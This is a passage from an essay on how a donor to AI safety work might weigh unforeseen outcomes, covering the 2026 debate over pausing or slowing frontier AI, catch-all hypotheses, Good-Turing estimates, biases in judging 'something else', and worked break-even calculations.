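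Better data wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Analysts often evaluate a new policy by fitting a model to past data and using it to predict what the policy would achieve. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that the predicted benefits can be large and spurious even if the model is accurate and well calibrated, the past data come from random assignment, and the analysts test the policy on data they held back. People who estimate the effects of AI safety work rarely have even these safeguards.

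### Racing, pausing and waiting 60 to 90 days

In autumn 2026, people arguing about AI policy often framed the choice as racing or pausing, but each word covered several actions. The blogger Scott Alexander started one dispute by arguing against "SURA" ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). He wanted to leave room for a "plan C", in which the more careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this amounts to racing. But Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander as most wanting a mutual pause that includes governments and, failing that, a pause agreed among the companies most concerned about safety.

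There are also several ways for one company to pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes training if nobody else follows. Irving argues that Alexander's case against stopping unilaterally fails for this version. If he is right, Alexander has shown at most that one kind of pause is worse than plan C, which doesn't settle whether a company should pause.

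Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for slowing AI development without pausing it. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on how developers build it. In a decision table, the credence in catastrophe would therefore differ from row to row. He outlines a law that would require outside testing of frontier models, put independent evaluators inside the companies, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

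If the proposal is good, it undermines any argument that we should pause because pausing beats racing, or that we should race because pausing is infeasible. It doesn't show whether pausing is better than racing. An intermediate speed also won't necessarily have an intermediate value, since a short wait could be worse than either pausing or racing if careful developers lost their lead without gaining enough time to make anything safe.

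People who prefer a full pause mostly think the wait is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the testing rules and calls the waiting period a good first step. From his modelling, he estimates with wide uncertainty that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

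Others object to what Anthropic is doing in the meantime. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will voluntarily wait 14 days and has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström calculates that if AI is six generations away from escaping control, waiting 14 days per generation would add only 84 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, adds that Amodei could abandon the project altogether, so going full speed ahead isn't his only alternative.

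Opponents of any such rule dispute its costs. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses making small custom models can't. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and strip out their safeguards. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the companies to slow down voluntarily if they want to, and to rely on product liability instead of an approval process to police AI. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute before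 Amodei published his plan, also favours light-touch regulation.

These people are partly filling in different tables, because they can take different actions. Congress can impose a 60-to-90-day wait on every American developer. Anthropic can impose one only on itself, and Häggström complains that it won't without guarantees that its competitors will too. No one can bring about a worldwide pause alone. The donor can at most fund a campaign for one, and to value that campaign she must estimate how much her money would raise the chance of a pause. If a pause is unlikely, as Amodei believes, her money may raise that chance only slightly, but the campaign still belongs in her table. A 0.01-point increase in the probability of a pause that cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5% would be worth 5 units, half as much as the sure 10.

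## Setting a probability for what is not on the list

A donor who has searched for missing outcomes and actions will still have missed some. How much that matters depends on the total probability *q* of the states she left out and the programme's average lead *d* in those states. If *d* is −10,000 units, as in the earlier illustration, the programme's lead of 90 disappears once *q* reaches about 0.9%. So it would help her to know whether *q* is nearer 0.1% or 10%, though she doesn't need its exact value.

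Her two columns already cover every future, so she first has to decide what *q* is the probability of. She can divide each column into the futures she had in mind when she chose her numbers and a catch-all for the rest. The probability of the two catch-alls together is *q*. (How good or bad those futures would be is a separate problem.)

### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science ran into this problem when they tried to assign probabilities to theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives a simple example, in which a patient's symptoms may come from a disease that nobody has discovered.

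The catch-all hypothesis is the hypothesis that all the available theories are false. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* cites the standard source, Abner Shimony's essay *Scientific Inference* (1970), for this definition. According to the same paper, the hypothesis matters to anyone who argues by elimination, because ruling out every available theory but one doesn't justify believing the remaining theory if there are probably good theories that nobody has thought of.

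The statistician Leonard Savage had proposed much the same thing in a discussion published in 1962, and the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reproduces the exchange. George Barnard, another statistician, objected that the probabilities of hypotheses add up to 1 only if someone has listed all the hypotheses, which nobody can ever do. Savage replied that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". He granted that lists are often less complete than they look. For example, someone who asks for the melting point of californium assumes that it melts, but it might turn straight into gas or soften gradually like glass.

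Savage thought that the catch-all's prior probability (its probability before the new evidence) was usually "definitely very small", though poorly defined. Shimony disagreed. His main principle, which he restates in *Vindication*, is that a seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough that it could later be accepted. But he also thought science was difficult. According to Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, he concluded that the hypotheses on the list should have fairly low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one, because the theory that eventually succeeds is often one that nobody has yet conceived. Yet he advised against giving the catch-all a number, as Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) point out in *New Theory about Old Evidence*. That may be wise advice for a scientist, but the donor needs a number to multiply *q* by.

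### How likely the evidence would be

Barnard's other objection to Savage has proved harder to answer. Nobody can give the probability that a penny comes up heads under the hypothesis "something else", because that hypothesis is too vague to yield a prediction.

This matters because of how evidence changes probabilities. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis *H* after evidence *E* is:

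P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) ÷ P(*E*)

P(*E* | *H*) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. To get P(*E*), one multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adds up the products. That sum includes the catch-all hypothesis, "something else", so without a likelihood for it nobody can calculate the new probability of any hypothesis on the list.

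Wenmackers and Romeijn give an example of how large the effect can be. A food inspector assumes that 1% of dishes carry salmonella in kitchens that take precautions and 20% in kitchens that don't. She tests five dishes from one kitchen, and all are positive. The chance of this is 0.032% if the kitchen doesn't take precautions and one in 10 billion if it does. If she began with equal credence in these two hypotheses and none in anything else, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen doesn't take precautions.

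Suppose she had reserved 1% for "something else". If five positive results were certain under that hypothesis, its probability would rise from 1% to 98%. If the results had only a one in 10,000 chance under it, its probability would fall to 0.6%. In the example, the inspector then realises that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. Until she thinks of this, she has no good way to choose either of these likelihoods, or any other.

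Salmon calls the likelihood on the catch-all "totally intractable", because estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science. He therefore recommends comparing theories only with each other. Dividing the formula for one hypothesis by the formula for another cancels P(*E*), including the catch-all term within it. The inspector can then say that a careless kitchen is now 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one, whatever other explanations there may be.

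Dennis Lindley had given Barnard a similar answer. He said that a statistician's probabilities are conditional on nothing new turning up, and he called the probability of something new ε, the letter mathematicians use for small quantities. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1 and that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance."

Barnard also complained that conditional probabilities are hard to compare. Two analysts who give the same figure may still disagree about the overall risk. Suppose both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, setting aside whatever they haven't thought of. If one has a catch-all of 1% and the other a catch-all of 50%, the first analyst's overall figure must be at least 9.9%, while the second's could be as low as 5%.

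At the 1962 discussion, I. J. Good suggested making a conditional bet, which is called off if the condition fails. The donor can't do this, because the programme won't return her money if the future turns out to be one she never considered. Knowing the ratio between the probabilities of two listed possibilities isn't enough for her either, because her formula also has a term for the unlisted ones.

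Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the catch-all but represent belief in it with a set of probability functions instead of one. They suggest alternating between a "vocal" version, in which the catch-all has an indefinite probability, and a "silent" one, in which all probabilities are conditional on the listed hypotheses. This avoids claiming knowledge that nobody has, but someone who says only that *q* is between 0 and 1 can't calculate an expected value.

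De Canson denies that the catch-all is especially hard to judge. Her reader with the wrapped book may know that the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, which is good evidence for "neither a novel nor poems" even if the reader can't think of what else it might be. Yet the reader might have no idea whether a novel is more likely than poems. For science, she cites Henri Poincaré's remark about the ruins of theories piling up on one another, which might make a physicist confident that today's theories will be abandoned too.

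She seems right that we can know something about a catch-all without knowing what is in it. Salmon himself gives a good example from the 19th century, when neither the wave theory nor the particle theory of light could explain the dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight. With hindsight, he says, the catch-all was looking very strong, and the lines later helped overthrow classical physics. When everything on a list explains the evidence badly, we have some reason to suspect that the list is missing something. But this kind of evidence supports "quite likely" or "not very likely" much better than it supports a number.

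### Counting the kinds seen only once

Good published a way to get a number in 1953. He credited the basic idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes during the war. Given a series of cases sorted into kinds, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next case will be of a new kind is:

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of cases

Suppose an analyst has records of 40 AI incidents, and eight kinds of incident appear only once. The estimated probability that the next incident will be of a new kind is 8 ÷ 40, or 0.2. This makes sense because eight of the recorded incidents have no match among the other 39, so each of them would have been a surprise if it had happened last.

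Suppose the *n* cases are independent draws and kind *i* has probability *pᵢ*. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is the sum of *n pᵢ* (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds. Dividing by *n* gives the sum of *pᵢ* (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which equals the chance that the last case is of a kind absent from the *n* − 1 before it. The method doesn't require knowing how many kinds there are or what the unseen ones are like, so it avoids Barnard's objection.

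However, the estimate depends on how the analyst sorts the incidents. It is 1 if she describes all 40 in enough detail to make each one unique, and 0 if she uses three broad categories that each contain several incidents.

The cases also have to come from one unchanging process. AI systems change quickly, and incidents involving chatbots may be a poor guide to what agents with access to email and bank accounts will do. The problem is worse for unprecedented events, because there have been no AI takeovers to sort into kinds, and a catastrophe that ended civilisation would also end the record of incidents. Even a perfect estimate would give only the chance that the next incident is of a new kind, and most new kinds are presumably minor.

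The donor might get more use out of the method by applying it to her own search. Suppose she asks 40 people separately to name one way the programme could backfire, and eight of the answers come from only one person each. The chance that the next person will say something new is then about 8 in 40, or 20%, so she should probably keep asking. If nobody gives a unique answer, she has nearly exhausted what people like these can think of, though they could all be missing the same thing.

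### Allowing for a flawed argument

A different approach starts from the argument that produced a risk estimate. An analyst who puts a risk at one in a million is really saying that this is the risk if her reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is often far larger than the risk itself. Write *p* for the risk if the argument is sound, *f* for the chance that it is flawed, and *r* for the risk if it is:

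total risk = (1 − *f*) × *p* + *f* × *r*

Suppose *p* is 1 in a million, *f* is 1 in 1,000 and *r* is 1 in 100. The first term is then about 1 in a million and the second is 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a mistake.

One example is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, and no more than 8. The bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly treated one form of the lithium in its fuel as inert. Their margin of error didn't cover the actual yield because it was based on the same mistaken physics.

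For *f*, Ord and colleagues suggest looking at how often journals retract papers. This gives a rough minimum, as many wrong papers are never retracted. There is no such record for *r*, the risk if the argument is wrong in some unknown way. Estimating *r* raises Barnard's question about the penny again, because *r* is a probability given "something else". Changing *r* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 increases the total from 11 in a million to 101 in a million.

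The correction matters most for very small estimates. It hardly affects the donor's 10% risk of catastrophe, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake can't change that figure by more than 0.09 percentage points. But the case for the programme depends on a cut of only 0.01 points. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the argument for that cut is flawed. If the programme would in that case have no effect on average, its expected benefit falls from 100 units to 90, and it still leads by a wide margin. If it would instead raise the risk by 0.08 points, its expected benefit falls to 10 units and it no longer leads.

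### Correcting a guess for known bias

Most people who assign a probability to "something else" are guessing. Psychologists have measured how inaccurate such guesses can be. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch.

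Other participants saw the same diagram with three of the six branches missing. They should have moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it.

| Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | – |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

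The right-hand column adds the shares that people with the full diagram gave to the removed branches and to "all other problems". People whose diagram left out the battery didn't notice how much was missing, although a flat battery is the first thing most drivers would think of. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Telling people to think about what the diagram left out only partly corrected it.

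Hirt and Castellan (1988) suggested that part of the effect arises because people put the missing cause in another category rather than forget it. Someone who sees no branch for the ignition may file an ignition fault under a neighbouring branch instead of under "all other problems". AI scenarios have vaguer boundaries than car parts, so people could easily do the same with them.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) developed a more general account, *Support Theory*. On their account, people judge descriptions of events, and a description seems more probable the more evidence it brings to mind. If *s*(*A*) is the support for description *A*, the judged probability of *A* as opposed to *B* is:

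*s*(*A*) ÷ [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)]

Breaking a description into parts tends to raise the total probability people give it, because the parts remind them of possibilities that the whole didn't. In one experiment, people put the probability that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. "Something else" is about as vague as a description can be, so people are likely to give it too low a probability.

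That suggests breaking the catch-all into parts, but the resulting probability depends on which parts are chosen. Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease. If a donor's examples of unforeseen AI outcomes are all far-fetched, writing them down may lead her to set the catch-all's probability too low.

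Could she just correct her guess? It is easiest to do this with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. In both of the shortened diagrams, the odds that people gave to "all other problems" were too low by a factor of about 5.4. So one might try:

corrected odds of "something else" = 5.4 × judged odds

A donor whose first guess is 2% would then raise it to about 10%. But the factor of 5.4 comes from an experiment in which the researchers had removed about half of the probability. The same correction would raise the estimate of the people who saw the full diagram from 7.8% to 31%, although the researchers had hidden nothing from them. The right correction depends on how much the list is missing, which is what the donor wanted to find out, so the experiments give her a good reason to raise her first guess but no way to determine by how much.

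### Agreeing with one's better-informed self

Steele and Stefánsson propose a rule for people who expect to become aware of more possibilities. In their example, someone deciding whether to go to the beach has thought of sunny and cloudy weather. She hasn't thought of mist, but she suspects that there is a third kind of weather she has overlooked. Her credences are 0.4 for sun, 0.4 for cloud and 0.2 for the catch-all.

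They argue that if she expects to find the third kind more probable once she realises what it is, she should find it more probable already. Her later self will be as rational and well informed as she is, and aware of more, so she has no reason to disagree with that later self. They call the rule Awareness Reflection, after a similar principle that Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 for ordinary learning. It requires her current credence to equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks her later credence is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, her credence in the catch-all should now be 0.3, not 0.2.

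They also give a Dutch book argument, which aims to show that someone who breaks the rule will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that her later credence in the third kind of weather will be 0.1. But even on the assumption that this happens, her credence now is 0.2. By her own lights, each of these bets is fair:

| Bet | Price | Pays |
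|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 | £100 if her credence becomes 0.1 and the weather is neither sunny nor cloudy |
| 2 | £10 | £20 if her credence doesn't become 0.1 |
| 3 | £5 | £10 if her credence becomes 0.1 |

She pays £25 in total. If her credence doesn't become 0.1, she collects £20 from the second bet and has lost £5. If it does, she collects £10 from the third. The bookmaker then pays her £10 for her promise to pay him £100 if the weather is neither sunny nor cloudy, which is a fair price at her new credence. The first bet covers anything she owes him on that promise, so she has again lost £5.

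The argument works only if she has credences about her own future credences and is certain that nothing will disturb her judgement in the meantime. Steele and Stefánsson mention mind-altering drugs, and experiences that change how a person sees the world. They consider the worry that nobody can meet the first condition, since people can't describe what they haven't thought of. They reply that she only needs to predict how discovering something new will affect her confidence in things she already has in mind, not what the discovery will be. They conclude that the rule is a real constraint on belief, but admit that one can also read it as describing how a sensible person arrives at her credences anyway.

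The rule won't give the donor a value for *q*. It only requires her credence now to equal the average she expects her later credence to have, whether that is 2% or 20%. She can still use it to spot a common mistake. Suppose she started with 2% for the catch-all, raised it to 5% after talking to colleagues and to 9% after a month of reading, and fully expects to raise it again. She is breaking the rule, and should move now to the figure she expects to reach. Steele and Stefánsson defend a similar rule for preferences. Under that rule, if she predicts that she would prefer the rival use of the money after becoming aware of more possibilities, with nothing else about her changed, she should prefer it now.

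### Published figures for unforeseen risks

A few people have estimated the probability of unforeseen catastrophes. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He gave 1 in 10 to AI that doesn't share human values, the largest single risk, and 1 in 30 to unforeseen risks from human activity. The estimate for unforeseen risks is the same as his estimate for engineered pandemics and more than 30 times his estimate for nuclear war. He gave another 1 in 50 to "other" human-caused risks. Ord described these figures as rough personal judgements.

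A set of forecasts sometimes implies a probability for "other". In a tournament that Karger and colleagues reported in 2023, forecasters with outstanding records gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 1%. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, and nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters together added about 0.1 percentage points. That leaves roughly half of the total without a named cause. But medians from separate questions don't have to add up, so the gap may not reflect anyone's opinion about unforeseen risks.

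The donor shouldn't use Ord's 1 in 30 as her *q*, because she can leave out any unforeseen catastrophe that would happen whichever option she chose. Steele and Stefánsson similarly point out that someone choosing a pension can ignore the chance of a meteorite killing everyone, since it would ruin every investment equally. Such a catastrophe would still affect the donor's comparison, because preventing an AI catastrophe achieves less if something else destroys the future anyway. If she hasn't already allowed for this, a 1 in 30 chance of such a catastrophe reduces the programme's benefit from 100 units to about 97, and its lead from 90 to about 87.

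## Setting a value for what is not on the list

Suppose the donor settles on 20% as the probability of the catch-all. She also needs a value for the futures in it, although she can't name any of them. She only has to estimate how much better or worse they would be if she funded the safety programme instead of spending the money elsewhere, not how good they would be overall.

### How bad the unknown would have to be

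As before, the programme's overall lead over the rival is (1 − *q*) × *D* + *q* × *d*, where *D* is its lead in the futures she considered and *d* its lead in the ones she didn't. The programme stops being the better choice when this total falls below zero, which happens when:

*d* < −(1 − *q*) × *D* ÷ *q*

With *q* at 0.2 and *D* at 90, the break-even point is −0.8 × 90 ÷ 0.2, or −360. The donor should still fund the programme unless it does more than 360 units worse than the rival, on average, in the futures she hasn't thought of. The rival's sure gain accounts for 10 of those units. To lose the other 350, the programme would have to raise the chance of catastrophe in those futures by 0.035 percentage points, three and a half times the 0.01-point cut she expects from it in the futures she has thought of.

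| Probability of the catch-all | Break-even value of *d* | Rise in the risk of catastrophe needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −8,910 | 0.89 points |
| 10% | −810 | 0.08 points |
| 20% | −360 | 0.035 points |
| 50% | −90 | 0.008 points |

If a catastrophe were a thousand times as bad, the programme would do a thousand times as much good in the futures she considered, but any extra risk it created would also do a thousand times as much harm. With *q* at 20%, the break-even rise in risk would only go from 0.035 points to just under 0.04. So a defender can't answer a worry about unlisted harms by pointing to the size of the future.

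The formula assumes that the catch-all is equally likely whatever the donor does. If the programme makes unconsidered futures more likely, she also has to know how much better or worse they are than the considered ones. Suppose they are worse by 100,000 units on average, a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. A programme that raised their probability from 20% to 20.1% would then lose another 100 units, which is more than its original lead.

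It is hard to tell even whether a project makes unconsidered futures more or less likely. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, models research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. His catch-all covers every future except those in which rogue AIs, benevolent humans or malevolent humans lock in their values and start colonising space. He supposes that the research could lower the catch-all's probability by up to 2.1 percentage points or raise it by up to 2.6, and he calls all his figures wild guesses.

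### A column headed "??"

Steele and Stefánsson give the catch-all its own column in the decision table, headed "??". Their main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. Nobody has tried it at close to the scale needed to counter climate change, and most of its side effects are unknown.

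They imagine a policy-maker who would rather use the technique than not in every event she can list, but who still decides against it. With invented figures, her table might look like this:

| | Would work as planned (60%) | Would cause smog (30%) | ?? (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use it | 100 | 40 | −1,000 | −28 |
| Don't use it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her decision not to use the technique is based on expected value rather than caution. Although using it has a positive expected value over the listed events, the expected value over the whole table is negative.

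If the policy-maker favoured geoengineering now but expected to turn against it once she understood it better, she would break Steele and Stefánsson's rule that she should already prefer what she expects to prefer once she is aware of more. Someone who broke this rule would pay to stop her better-informed self from cancelling the project, and so would pay to act on less information. Steele and Stefánsson contrast this with a parent who has a vasectomy while the sleepless nights are still fresh in his memory. He also limits his later choices, but he does so when he knows most about what small children are like. So if the policy-maker opposes geoengineering, her reason must already be in her "??" column.

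An observer can infer from her decision a limit on how good or bad she thinks the unlisted outcomes are. In the listed events, using the technique is better than not using it by an average of 80 units. With 10% probability on the catch-all, the two options break even if using the technique is worse by an average of 720 units in the unlisted events. Her refusal implies that she expects it to be worse than that, and agreeing would have implied that she expected it to be no worse.

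This shows what her choice commits her to, but it doesn't help her make it. Anyone who dislikes geoengineering can justify refusing it by writing a large enough negative number under "??", and an enthusiast can write a positive one. The column is still useful because both have to state a number that others can question.

A separate column also doesn't cover everything missing. Steele and Stefánsson divide "causes severe smog" into a version in which everything else stays normal and a version in which something else changes too. The second version is a small catch-all inside a listed event, and the donor's two columns contain similar ones. DiGiovanni argues that finer categories won't solve the problem, because each will need its own catch-all.

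### Assuming that unknown effects cancel out

The simplest value for *d* is zero. With *q* at 20%, the programme's lead then falls from 90 to 72. (If "cancel out" means that the programme has no effect on the unlisted futures, *d* is −10, because the rival still gains its 10 units there. The lead is then 70.)

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the unpredictable long-run effects of trivial choices plausibly cancel out in expectation. Whether someone goes shopping on a particular day will almost certainly affect who is born centuries later, and one of those people might be unusually good or bad. But nobody has any reason to think that shopping is more likely than staying at home to lead to the good ones, so the shopper can ignore these effects.

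Greaves and MacAskill treat philanthropy differently. People fund AI safety research to make AI safer, and they think it would be too pessimistic to insist that the research is as likely to backfire as to succeed. This supports a positive value for *D*, because the intended effect is already on the donor's list. It doesn't show whether the effects she hasn't thought of are good or bad overall.

*A case for ignoring unawareness*, a reply to DiGiovanni, also suggests a pragmatic reason to leave the column blank. If unawareness leaves us with no good reason to choose one action over another, we may as well assume that it doesn't. The essay acknowledges DiGiovanni's answer that people have other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, which might favor a different action. In any case, this argument is a reason to act as if *d* were zero, not evidence that it is.

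### When a discovery upsets the balance

Someone who assumes that unknown effects cancel out has to decide what to think when one of them comes to light. DiGiovanni describes a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have feelings. She realises that her campaign could help misaligned AIs take over by making people more sympathetic to them. To use Bayes' theorem to decide whether she should now expect the effects she still hasn't discovered to be bad too, she would need to know how likely she was to notice this one under each hypothesis about what else is in the catch-all. DiGiovanni sees no principled way to choose those likelihoods precisely enough to guide her decision.

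Even the direction of the change is unclear, because it depends on what she assumes about the catch-all. Suppose she knows that it contains ten equally important effects, five good and five bad. Finding a bad one leaves five good and four bad, so she should be slightly more hopeful about the rest. Now suppose that she has no idea how many of the ten are bad, and considers every number from zero to ten equally likely. If she is equally likely to come across any of the ten, finding a bad one raises the probability that the next will be bad from 1/2 to 2/3, so she should be less hopeful about the rest.

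This doesn't by itself refute the assumption that unknown effects cancel out. Someone about to toss a fair coin knows that her credence in heads will soon be 0 or 1, but 50% is still the right credence until the coin lands. Likewise, the donor can expect her next discovery to move *d* away from zero without knowing which way. As long as the possible moves balance on average, zero is still a reasonable value for now. Steele and Stefánsson's rule about agreeing with one's better-informed self gives the same answer. The assumption is doubtful only if she has some reason to expect the moves not to balance.

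### Extrapolating from a biased sample

The donor could instead assume that the unlisted effects resemble the listed ones, rather than that they cancel out. Then *d* is also 90, and so is the overall lead. This would be sensible if the effects she has thought of were a fair sample of all the effects, as the people in a good opinion poll are a fair sample of voters.

DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that they are. People who want to act may find it easier to think of effects that favour acting, while those who fear risk or would rather keep their money may more easily think of reasons not to. What people think of also depends on their interests, what they happen to read, whom they talk to and which ideas caught on early in their community.

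Suppose the donor has thought of 30 considerations in favour of the programme and 10 against it, all equally important. What remains to be discovered depends on how easily she notices each kind:

| Share she notices | Considerations in total | Still undiscovered |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of those in favour, 40% of those against | 75 in favour, 25 against | 45 in favour, 15 against |
| 60% of those in favour, 20% of those against | 50 in favour, 50 against | 20 in favour, 40 against |
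| 30% of those in favour, 50% of those against | 100 in favour, 20 against | 70 in favour, 10 against |

What she has seen so far fits three cases. If she notices favourable and unfavourable considerations equally easily, the undiscovered ones favour the programme by three to one, just as her list does. If she notices favourable ones three times as easily, the full set is evenly balanced and the undiscovered ones are two to one against the programme. If she notices drawbacks more easily, the programme is better than her list suggests.

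DiGiovanni concludes that we can't claim our biases cancel out, because we don't know which way they lean overall. He seems right that nobody can justify a value of exactly zero, but the donor only needs *d* to be above −360.

In the table, 20 more considerations in favour than against gives the programme a lead of 90 units. If undiscovered considerations carry the same weight, a surplus of 20 against gives −90, and the programme still leads by 54 overall. The value would reach −360 only if the undiscovered considerations against the programme outnumbered those in favour by 80. If she notices 60% of the considerations in favour, this would mean she notices only about 9% of those against. That is a strong bias, but perhaps not an impossible one for someone who works in AI safety and whose friends do too.

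So bias of this kind only weakens the case for the programme, as long as no single undiscovered consideration is much more important than the rest. That may well be false. DiGiovanni argues that an action's overall long-run effect is far more sensitive to overlooked factors than its effect on a local goal is, because so many unfamiliar mechanisms can influence the long-run effect. He mentions that AI control research might make AI companies complacent, or raise the chance of a great-power war fought with new weapons. He also thinks it is unclear whether a future in which humans colonise space would be better than one in which misaligned AIs do, because each could take so many forms. Anyone who has read his essay already has these possibilities on their list, but they give some idea of how important the undiscovered ones could be.

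DiGiovanni's guesses about AI control research run from a 2-point fall to a 1-point rise in the probability that rogue AIs lock in their values. If we scale the range down so that its best case matches the donor's 0.01-point cut, its worst case is a 0.005-point rise, which would put the programme 60 units behind the rival. With *q* at 20%, *d* would have to be −660 for the catch-all to account for that result, well past the break-even point. However, −660 comes from only one end of a range that he says he made up. He uses ranges because he thinks any single number would be arbitrary, which raises the separate question of whether the two options can still be compared.

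### Learning from past surprises

The donor could look at how surprises have turned out for other people instead of guessing which way her own biases lean. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that the policy-maker might put a negative value under "??" because the unforeseen results of major technological change have tended to disrupt nature and society in harmful ways. Grant and Quiggin (2012) argue more generally in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* that if most surprises are unpleasant, analyzing only the known risks makes poorly understood options look better than they are.

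Suppose the donor finds records of 20 similar programmes, and 16 of them went roughly as their funders expected. Something nobody had foreseen affected the other four, leaving three of them 500 units behind the alternative and one 600 units ahead. That suggests a *q* of 20% and a *d* of −225, which puts her programme 27 units ahead. But with only four such cases, changing one can reverse the result. If the programme that ended up ahead had instead ended up 500 units behind, *d* would be −500 and her programme would be 28 units behind.

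A donor also has to choose which past cases count as similar. Steele and Stefánsson's conservationist hoped to do what Australians did in the 1920s, when they released a moth to eat the prickly pear. The moth destroyed the cactus, but some other animals that Australians brought in to control pests did a lot of harm. A donor can classify an AI safety programme as a new technology, a safety measure or a research charity, and each class may have a different record. If new technologies usually bring bad surprises, their record could count in the programme's favour, because it is a reason to support people who are trying to make a new technology safer. No record includes effects on the distant future, since they haven't happened yet.

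Grant and Quiggin (2013) show in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* that, on the standard logical account of belief, a person can't believe that there is something she is unaware of. But she can remember overlooking things before and can see other people overlooking things now, so she has inductive grounds for expecting that she has missed something. They say that this kind of reasoning doesn't yield well-defined probabilities, so it can't give her an expected value.

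They propose rules of caution instead, based on the precautionary principle from environmental policy. Their example is a project that may have hazards nobody has thought of. Suppose, with invented figures, that the project earns 100 units and has a 50% chance of causing damage. The damage would normally be 100 units, but there is a 40% chance that the site has a worse hazard, which would raise the damage to 400. The decision-maker hasn't thought of this hazard, but she can pay 10 units for a study that would reveal it.

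| Policy | Expected value as she calculates it | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 50 | −10 |
| Reject without a study | 0 | 0 |
| Commission a study, then approve unless it reveals a worse hazard | 40 | 20 |

If she trusts her calculation, she approves the project without a study and loses 10 units on average. Grant and Quiggin's strong rule forbids any policy that could bring an unpleasant surprise if she has a secure alternative, so she rejects the project. She can't commission the study either, because she might pay for it and then have to abandon the project. Their modified rule permits a risky policy with a fallback that limits the loss, so she can commission the study. They prove that, in cases like this, the modified rule does better than the strong one if an unpleasant surprise has a probability below one half.

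The donor could apply the modified rule by funding the programme in stages and stopping if it seems to be doing harm. But this works only if she can detect an unforeseen harm before it becomes permanent. If the programme made AI companies complacent, for example, she might not find out until it was too late to undo the damage.

The strong rule would presumably tell her to take the sure 10 units, but no real charity is that secure, and neither is letting AI developers carry on as they are. Grant and Quiggin acknowledge that without a secure option, the precautionary principle might rule out everything, which is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's main complaint about it. Whether the rules help also depends on facts that the decision-maker can't check at the time. For instance, the strong rule beats her own calculation only if the policy she would otherwise have chosen actually has a negative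 expected value.

### A taste for surprise

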